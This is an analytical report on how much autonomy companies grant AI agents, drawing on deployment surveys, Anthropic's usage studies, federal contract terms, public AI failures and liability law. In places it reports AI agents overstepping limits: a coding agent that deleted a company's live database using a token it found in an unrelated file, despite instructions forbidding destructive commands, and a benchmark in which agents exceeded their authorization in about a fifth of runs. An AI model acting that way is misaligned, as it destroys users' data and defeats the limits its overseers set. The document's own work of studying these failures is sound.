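Strangers are in a worse position than customers, because they never had a chance to ask for a guarantee. In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law to create companies run entirely by AI agents. The companies would have to pay for harm the agents cause out of their own assets. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of that rule but point out that the bill doesn't create a registry or require the companies to disclose their owners, so a victim might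 never find out whom to sue.

Supporters disagree about whether the market can fill these gaps. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a register whose top tier requires a surety bond, a sum the operator forfeits if it breaks its obligations. He thinks legal protections for registered agents would attract enough volunteers to make a mandate unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues want compulsory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare, and Catalini and colleagues favor strict liability and compulsory insurance. If these two groups are right, accountable autonomy depends on laws that most countries would still have to pass.

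It also depends on technology that is still new. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identities, permissions and logs would work at scale. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more confident, because software can sometimes constrain an AI agent more strongly than the law constrains a human one. For example, a payment server can block any transfer above $2,500. Such a limit would protect strangers as well as customers, but it is also a bound on the agent's autonomy.

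### The questions that divide the three positions

All three positions predict many approval gates while agents make frequent mistakes, so the number of gates in use today doesn't show which is right. Better evidence would come from what firms do with their gates as error rates fall, or after a vendor offers to pay for the errors. The table shows what each position predicts firms will do.

| Question | The market favors bounded AI | Autonomy wins | Accountability is enough |
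|---|---|---|---|
| What do firms deploy? | Limited systems, even when freer ones are available | Freer agents with each generation of models | Free agents wherever someone solvent stands behind them |
| How do they react to failures? | They add limits and keep them | They fix the fault and go on automating | They pay, then ask for better logs and contracts |
| Do law and sector rules track autonomy? | Yes, and duties grow as human approval disappears | They delay autonomy, then give way | They require a responsible party and leave autonomy to the firm |
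| Which tasks go first? | Reversible, easily checked ones, and costly ones stay gated | The same ones, with costly tasks soon after | Tasks whose losses someone can price |
| What does insurance do? | Excludes autonomous agents or insists on limits | Little, since firms will go without cover | Covers autonomous agents at a price |
| Do approval gates last? | Yes, wherever errors are expensive | No, they go as agents improve | Only where the guarantor wants them |
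| Are AI developers affected? | Yes, through cautious customers | No, they free their own agents first | Only as far as they must pay for harm |

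## How much autonomy companies give the agents they deploy

Most companies that deployed AI agents in 2025 let them take only a few steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analyzed the answers about 86 systems that organizations were already using or piloting. Builders of 60 of these systems reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, and the number was at most ten for 68% of them and fewer than five for 47%. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, so teams apparently know how to build longer-running agents and cut them back before release.

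Many firms also decide the order of the work in advance. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 use fixed workflows, some with more than 20 subtasks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox. Firms also limit who uses their agents. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, and teams said they start there because errors do less harm and experts are on hand to catch them.

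Some teams already use a selective gate like the profitable one in the claims example. They have a second model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and they send the low-confidence answers to an expert. The expert also reviews a random sample of the high-confidence answers, which helps the team find the scoring model's mistakes.

Pan and colleagues recruited people through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, so their results may not represent companies in general. They studied only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so companies that rejected agents are missing. Even if the 60 systems were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. People who go to agent conferences are probably keener on autonomy than most managers, so a typical company may have allowed less. But the teams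 were using models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and companies may allow newer models more autonomy.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found that companies still set tight limits on agents, even in software development, where agents are comparatively good. It draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies and rates each company by the most advanced use of AI in its regular work. The scale runs from 0, where employees use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that help programmers. Four were at level 2, with agents that do bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, where several agents divide up subtasks under human direction. Four of the 12 had experimented with more advanced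 systems but hadn't adopted them.

At one of the level 2 companies, bounded code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. A company can evidently gain a lot from agents while people still check the agents' work. But the people interviewed described human review as a bottleneck that gets worse as agents produce more.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a broader survey by Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of the decisions agents made. About half of large companies' agent projects were still pilots or proofs of concept. The research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

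### Whether reliability or law sets the limit

Pan and colleagues also asked builders about their biggest challenge. 38% named "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. This suggests that reliability usually limits agents before the law does, because a team whose agent makes too many mistakes has to fix that before a regulator's objections would matter.

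Executives give a different impression. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* describes a 2026 survey of 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada, commissioned by Caylent, which sells cloud and AI services. When asked who in their company blocks the adoption of agents, 54.5% named security teams, 48% compliance and risk, 34.5% legal and procurement, and only 16% engineers. The two surveys are compatible, since Pan and colleagues asked builders what is difficult, while Caylent's survey asked leaders who objects. Pan and colleagues would also have missed any project that a compliance department stopped before it became a pilot.

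Unreliability can create legal obstacles to deploying agents. One of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied works under safety regulations and built an experimental group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. To use such a tool in safety work, the company had to document the limits of its behavior, which it couldn't do for a system that may give different answers to the same question. This requirement would have been much less of an obstacle for conventional software, which is more predictable. More reliable agents could therefore remove some legal obstacles without any change in the law.

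### What agents do in practice

Surveys depend on what people know and choose to report, but a model developer can observe some of its customers' agents directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on the company's models. A Claude model assessed each call in context for how much humans were involved and what could go wrong.

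By this count, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where errors are comparatively easy to test for.

The 73% is probably too high as a measure of human involvement visible to Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgments, they found that it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but that it sometimes saw a human where there was none. For example, a customer's message might appear in the record only because the agent was analyzing it. The figure also misses any review that a customer's staff do later in software Anthropic can't see.

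The 0.8% figure is also easy to misread because Anthropic counted actions rather than jobs. If an agent makes 200 reversible edits to a document in each job and then emails it to a client, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. Counting actions also gives extra weight to long coding jobs, in which an agent may edit files hundreds of times.

People seemed to watch the simplest work most closely. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each action becomes impractical when there are hundreds. A complex task can be harmless, so these figures don't show that people neglected the most dangerous work. Anthropic scored risk and autonomy separately, and few kinds of task scored high on both. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records,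 for instance, had fairly little autonomy, while those that sent meeting reminders had a lot.

### How users loosen control

Anthropic could follow whole working sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. At the time of the study, the product asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

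Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users, instead of approving each action, let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible causes. Newcomers may not have changed the default, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who disliked the product may also have left before they reached 750 sessions.

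The study concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is the way the longest turns grew. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the models' ability were the only limit, each new model should have brought a sudden jump. The growth was smooth instead, so other causes, such as users' growing trust, probably contributed. (The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users joined.)

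Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because its own figures measure how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, in tests where errors have no real consequences. An insurance company that gave an agent that much freedom would pay for many failures.

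The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users, at least, got better results while intervening less. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. The smooth growth in turn length shows that the agent's ability wasn't the only limit on how much autonomy users gave it, but they may still have been right to limit it.

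### When software takes over the approvals

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions for individual and small-team customers no longer required approval of each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Instead, a separate AI classifier checks actions and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

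Large organizations had more time to decide. Automatic checking was optional for enterprise customers at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before making it the default. Some companies had already chosen it, including Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

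Many of the old approval steps had involved little actual review. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

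The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But if a supervisor in the claims example caught only 13.6% of errors, the gate would save money at a 1% error rate only if an error cost more than about $5,900, compared with $1,000 for the more careful reviewer.

People review some approval requests more carefully than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A company might therefore benefit more from requiring approval for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones.

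*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice incorrect proposals planted as a test. Pan and colleagues' step counts don't include such checks, so an agent that stops after five steps for someone who always clicks "approve" would count as tightly bounded.

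### What executives say they would allow

Survey results on how much autonomy executives would give agents seem contradictory. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review's research service, only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Fortune*). In the Caylent survey a year later, 98% of leaders would let agents make changes to live systems autonomously under specific conditions.

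| What leaders said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| They fully trust agents to run core processes | 6% | 603 leaders, 2025 |
| They trust agents only with limited or routine tasks | 43% | 603 leaders, 2025 |
| They restrict agents to supervised or noncore uses | 39% | 603 leaders, 2025 |
| They would allow autonomous changes to live systems under some conditions | 98% | 200 leaders, 2026 |
| They prefer agents to resolve incidents alone, with human review afterwards | 8.5% | 200 leaders, 2026 |

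Most of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, though attitudes may also have changed in a year. The 6% were leaders who fully trusted agents with their company's most important work, while the 98% only had to be able to imagine some safeguard that would make an autonomous change acceptable. Respondents in the Caylent survey wanted guardrails such as automated tests, the ability to undo changes and even approval gates. The head of the insurance company could, without contradiction, refuse to let an agent settle claims alone and still let it update the company's website whenever the tests pass.

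In the Caylent survey, the same group's answers varied with the wording of the question. Of the 200 respondents, 196 would accept autonomous changes under some conditions, but only 17 preferred an agent that handles a fault in a live system by itself, with review afterwards. The most popular choice, at 30.5%, was an agent that raises the alarm and lets a person decide on the repair.

Both surveys also had sponsors with a commercial interest in the results. Workato, an automation company, and Amazon Web Services paid for the 2025 survey, and Caylent is a partner of Amazon Web Services. Low trust helps sell products that control agents, while high conditional acceptance supports selling the agents and controls together. Neither number is strong evidence of what companies have actually permitted.

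### What buyers put in contracts

A contract is better evidence of what a buyer wants, because the buyer has to negotiate for each term. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing standard terms for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required vendors to let the government oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. An agent would have had to summarize its intermediate steps and decision points and identify the sources it had retrieved. After a security incident involving government data, vendors would have had to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

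The draft didn't limit the number of steps an agent could take or require a person to approve its actions. An agency could have bought an agent that runs alone all day, provided that officials could watch it, stop it and later reconstruct its work. The government asked for auditability and left each agency to decide how much autonomy to allow, which is closer to the case for accountable agents than for bounded ones.

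GSA narrowed the draft after vendors objected, so even a buyer as large as the federal government couldn't decide on its own what it could inspect. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version applied only to language models that process government data. It also stated that vendors needn't disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

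The final clause took effect on October 19. It expressly covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's contract, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. A vendor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or worsens its performance. Will doesn't say whether the final clause keeps the first draft's paragraph on human oversight.

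Buyers often can't tell how reliable an AI product is, which weakens the case for bounded AI. These rights address that problem by letting the government test a model itself and stop using it if the results are bad, which gives vendors a reason to keep it reliable. But the clause doesn't generally cover AI that contractors use only internally. A consulting firm could have an autonomous agent research and draft a report for an agency without falling under these terms, as long as the firm doesn't give the agency access to the agent.

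Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found a different contractual concern at a company that needs to reproduce its past results. The company can do this only with the model version it originally used, so it needs its vendor to keep old models running. If the vendor replaces a model, even with a better one, the company's earlier work could become harder to audit.

Companies can also restrict agents they neither built nor bought. Some banks, for example, block outside agents from customer accounts. Their objection is about authorization, so greater reliability wouldn't answer it. They would turn away an agent that pays every bill correctly if it couldn't prove that the account holder had asked it to pay them.

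## What companies did after chatbots and agents failed

Most of the companies in the best-known AI failures continued using AI, though several also hired people or kept jobs they had planned to cut. The public cases don't neatly fit either the prediction that firms add lasting limits after a failure or the prediction that they fix the fault and keep automating. This is partly because some of the systems that disappointed their owners already had little autonomy.

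### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", so it was recruiting staff to make sure customers could always reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had only two freelance workers at that point. Klarna still didn't replace most employees who left, and a spokesperson called it "very much still AI-first".

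Klarna's chatbot was tightly bounded. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and soon passed him to a person. He praised it for not making things up. Judging by his test, the chatbot's problem was that it could do too little, and tighter limits wouldn't have helped.

Klarna brought people back into customer support and then announced a more autonomous product for shopping. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Siemiatkowski's plan as two levels of service, a basic one run by AI and a premium one with human staff. In November 2026 the company opened a waitlist for an assistant that finds a product and buys it for the customer, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

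The Commonwealth Bank of Australia also had trouble with a bounded system. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a "voice bot" that went live in June 2025 and worked out what each caller wanted before passing the call to a specialist. At the end of July the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts.

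The bank told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. It didn't say that the bot had malfunctioned. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank's mistake, then, was its forecast of how much work the bot would save, since a bot can send every caller to the right specialist and still leave the specialists with as many calls as before.

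The bank has since expanded its use of AI. In July 2026 it was preparing to use its agent for sorting retail customers' requests in other divisions too, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. It has also begun testing a budgeting and cash-flow assistant in its app, as CommBank (2026) announced in May. By the union's count, the bank cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) describes rounds that mainly affected technology staff. The bank says over 500 of those affected moved to other roles, and it attributes the latest round to "structural and operational" changes, so the total doesn't measure jobs lost to AI. Its chief executive and the heads of the three other large banks still had to answer questions about AI and offshore job cuts at a parliamentary hearing in November, according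 to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

The bank uses an approval gate for fraud detection. One of its agents watches for suspicious patterns around the clock and proposes new detection rules, but the fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect, according to CommBank (2026). The bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, so a bad rule could block many legitimate ones, and reviewing a rule once takes far less work than reviewing every payment it affects. These are good economic reasons for a gate, and nothing suggests that the bank added it because of the trouble with the voice bot.

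### Ford's veteran engineers

*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. It doesn't report that AI had taken their old jobs. The case is often told as Ford firing engineers, replacing them with AI and then begging them to return. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* says Ford is reemploying hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that replaced them.

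Ford admits it relied too much on AI. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters, according to Motor1, that the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and feeding it Ford's design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. The veterans now train younger engineers, reprogram AI tools that didn't work well and run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs. These reviews resemble an approval gate, although they cover the whole design and not just the AI's contribution.

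Ford kept its AI inspection system, which uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose and electrical connections. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can correct the fault before the part moves down the line. This is a bounded system, and Ford says it improves quality.

In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality. The company credits a culture change that gives experienced workers a larger role, along with its AI tools. Because Ford changed several things at once, the ranking can't show how much the veterans contributed. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, while it was hiring the veterans, but recalls are an even poorer guide for now because they often concern vehicles designed years earlier.

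### Agents that deleted live databases

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login details, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

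The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. An instruction is a weak bound if the agent can still run the forbidden commands. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete anything. He blames Railway for giving every token full access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

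Railway recovered the database within days. Previously, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. It also promised to make clearer what each token can do, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies are working together on better tools.

Agents can still delete volumes on Railway without a person's approval. The company still seeks customers who build with agents, and it recommends a connection service that uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. The two-day delay on deletions reduces the harm from an error but not the number of errors, and unlike an approval requirement, it causes almost no inconvenience when the deletion is correct. It helps only if someone notices the error within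 those two days. PocketOS's customers would have noticed by Saturday morning, but the deletion of an old archive might go unnoticed for months.

Replit, which also sells an AI coding tool, had a similar accident in July 2025, when its tool wiped a user's database. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that such tools still had basic reliability and safety problems, particularly in live systems.

### How often agents exceed their authority

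The PocketOS agent was able to delete the volume but wasn't authorized to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents exceed their authority in this way. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account.

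The study tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they finished the task (19.1%), so a company that checks only whether the work is done would miss these cases.

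In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when they faced only ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague requests and permitted routes that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents weren't assigned to ask. The simulated user also always answered promptly and refused every forbidden action, which a busy person might not do. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%, so nearly three quarters of the overstepping would remain. An agent that doesn't recognize a boundary may ask about something else and then cross it anyway. Giving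 the agent a token that can't delete volumes doesn't rely on the agent to recognize that boundary.

The paper suggests that an agent will overstep in about one of every five tasks a user delegates. That rate is too pessimistic for everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around known failures and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. But they also counted only the violations they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, and agents that work for hours have more opportunities to overstep.

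### Four kinds of response

A company can respond to a failure by bringing people back, adding a gate or permission limit, making a technical fix that leaves the agent's autonomy unchanged, or ending the project. McDonald's ended its AI drive-through project after three years, during which the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream order and put 260 Chicken McNuggets on one customer's order. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, but that dispute is mainly about liability.

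| Company | What went wrong | Main response | AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Lower quality of support | People brought back | Kept, with a shopping agent announced |
| Commonwealth Bank | Calls did not fall as forecast | People kept on | Expanded |
| Ford | AI tools did not ensure quality | Veterans hired | Kept, with people correcting faults |
| Railway (PocketOS) | Agent deleted a live database | Technical fix | Agents still welcome |
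| McDonald's | Wrong orders | Project ended | Drive-through system dropped |

The most common response, in three of the five cases, was to bring in or keep human workers. No company responded mainly by adding a gate or a permission limit, though Railway's promise to make token permissions clearer comes closest. Klarna's chatbot and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot already had narrow jobs, so there was little to limit, and these two cases are only weak evidence against the prediction that firms add limits after failures. Both companies had overestimated how many people a bounded system could replace. Railway's fix is harder to classify because it left agents free to act but made their actions reversible, which is one of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

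The five public cases are also a biased sample. A dismissed employee can talk to a union or a reporter, but companies don't usually announce that an engineer has removed an agent's permission to delete files. The sample therefore probably overrepresents companies bringing people back and underrepresents companies adding limits to their AI systems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their 44 original cases, which came from public sources in English.

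Publicity may also change how a company responds. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway fixed the problem after Crane's complaint spread online. A study of famous failures would include that prompt fix but miss the earlier case, in which the customer got an explanation of the rules.

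### What the Sinch survey adds

Sinch, which sells a communications platform to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries in 2026, including some at companies whose failures never made the news. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launching it. The leading reason was exposure of customer data, followed by made-up answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong, which is also a failure of auditability.

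Many of these companies kept using agents. In the survey, 62% of companies had agents in production, and 98% were increasing their spending on AI. If the 62% and the 74% that had rolled back an agent are both shares of all respondents, then at least 36% of respondents had rolled one back and still had others running. That is at least about half of the companies that had rolled one back. Competition may be one reason they persist. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

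Among companies with the most mature governance, 81% had rolled back an agent. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, says these companies see failures sooner because they monitor their agents better, and that they don't fail more often. His explanation is plausible, especially for data leaks, which a company with poor logs could easily miss.

The same gap could arise without any difference in monitoring. Companies with mature governance probably run more agents, and the survey counts a company if it has rolled back even one. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of being rolled back, a company with six agents would have a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with eight would have an 83% chance. Some companies may also have improved their governance because of a bad failure. And strict rules may require a company to withdraw an agent over a minor fault that companies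 with looser rules would tolerate.

Morris's explanation would be more convincing if Sinch showed that mature companies caught problems earlier and suffered less damage from each one. Data on the number of rollbacks per agent and the length of each would also help, because restoring an earlier version for an afternoon is very different from abandoning a product. Sinch, which has a commercial interest in the result, also found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than governance or spending did.

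### Forecasts of rehiring and cancellation

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. This is a forecast about a fairly small group, though many news stories treat it as a trend that has already happened. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. If half of those rehired, that would be about one customer-service department in ten.

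Some companies have begun to rehire. EMARKETER cites figures from the recruitment firm Robert Half showing that 32% of US hiring managers had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later hired for the same or a similar one. This can't confirm Gartner's forecast, because it covers managers in every kind of work and doesn't measure what share of those who cut jobs went on to rehire, or how many of the jobs they refilled. Employers are also still announcing cuts, and gave AI as a reason in 23% of US job-cut announcements in roughly the first half of 2026. In June it was the leading reason for the fourth month in a row.

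Gartner's other forecast, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, still has more than a year to go. Sinch counted companies that had withdrawn at least one agent, while Gartner's forecast is about the share of projects cancelled, so Sinch's 74% doesn't show that the forecast is coming true early. A company that shut down one of its ten agents would be in Sinch's 74% but would have cancelled only a tenth of its projects.

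## Who is liable when a chatbot or agent errs

Liability can make a firm pay for losses its AI system causes to others. But it favors bounded AI only if a firm pays more when its system acts alone than when a person approves each action, and few legal rules distinguish between the two cases.

### Four grounds for a claim

| Ground | What the injured person must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm took less care than was reasonable, and this caused harm | A clinic never tests its booking bot, which cancels an urgent appointment |
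| Strict product liability | A defect in a product caused harm, however careful the maker was | Faulty software steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian |
| Responsibility for an agent's acts | Someone acting for the firm did wrong in the course of that work | A recruiter uses AI to screen applicants for an employer and unlawfully rejects older ones |
| Contract | The firm broke a promise | A hotel's AI confirms a room at $90, and the hotel charges $200 |

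In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, as a claims adjuster acts for an insurer. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. Courts can treat it as a tool of the firm that uses it, or ask whether the company that supplied it was that firm's agent.

Contract law already makes some autonomy more expensive. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A firm that lets an agent buy supplies unsupervised may have to honor a bad deal that an approval step would have stopped.

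Negligence law is more flexible, because courts ask which precautions were reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A firm can use almost the same calculation to decide whether an approval gate is worthwhile, except that a court counts everyone's losses, not just the firm's.

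In the earlier insurance example, the agent errs on 1% of claims, and each error causes $1,500 of mold damage. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents $12 of damage per claim and costs $8, so by Hand's test it would be negligent to do without her. If the agent errs on only 0.1% of claims, she prevents $1.20 of damage for the same $8, and the company could reasonably remove her. Judges rarely have such exact numbers, but the example suggests that negligence law will stop favoring many gates as agents improve.

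### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. Air Canada refused a partial refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

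Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the answer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

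The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with only superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal, so a better-prepared company might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling an incremental step from earlier cases about preprogrammed tools.

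The ruling does not make autonomy more expensive than bounded use. Rivers held that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page. The award was also too small to justify Air Canada paying someone to check each answer. At C$1 per check, the checks would have cost more than the whole award after 812 answers. Correcting the chatbot, which the airline had already said it would do, was much cheaper.

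Some of the most serious claims against AI companies also involve systems that can only talk. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If they win, OpenAI will owe compensation for what ChatGPT said, and an approval gate on its actions would not have prevented that liability.

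### Workday and the employer's decision

A lawsuit over hiring software comes closer to tying liability to a system's autonomy. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every employer rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination.

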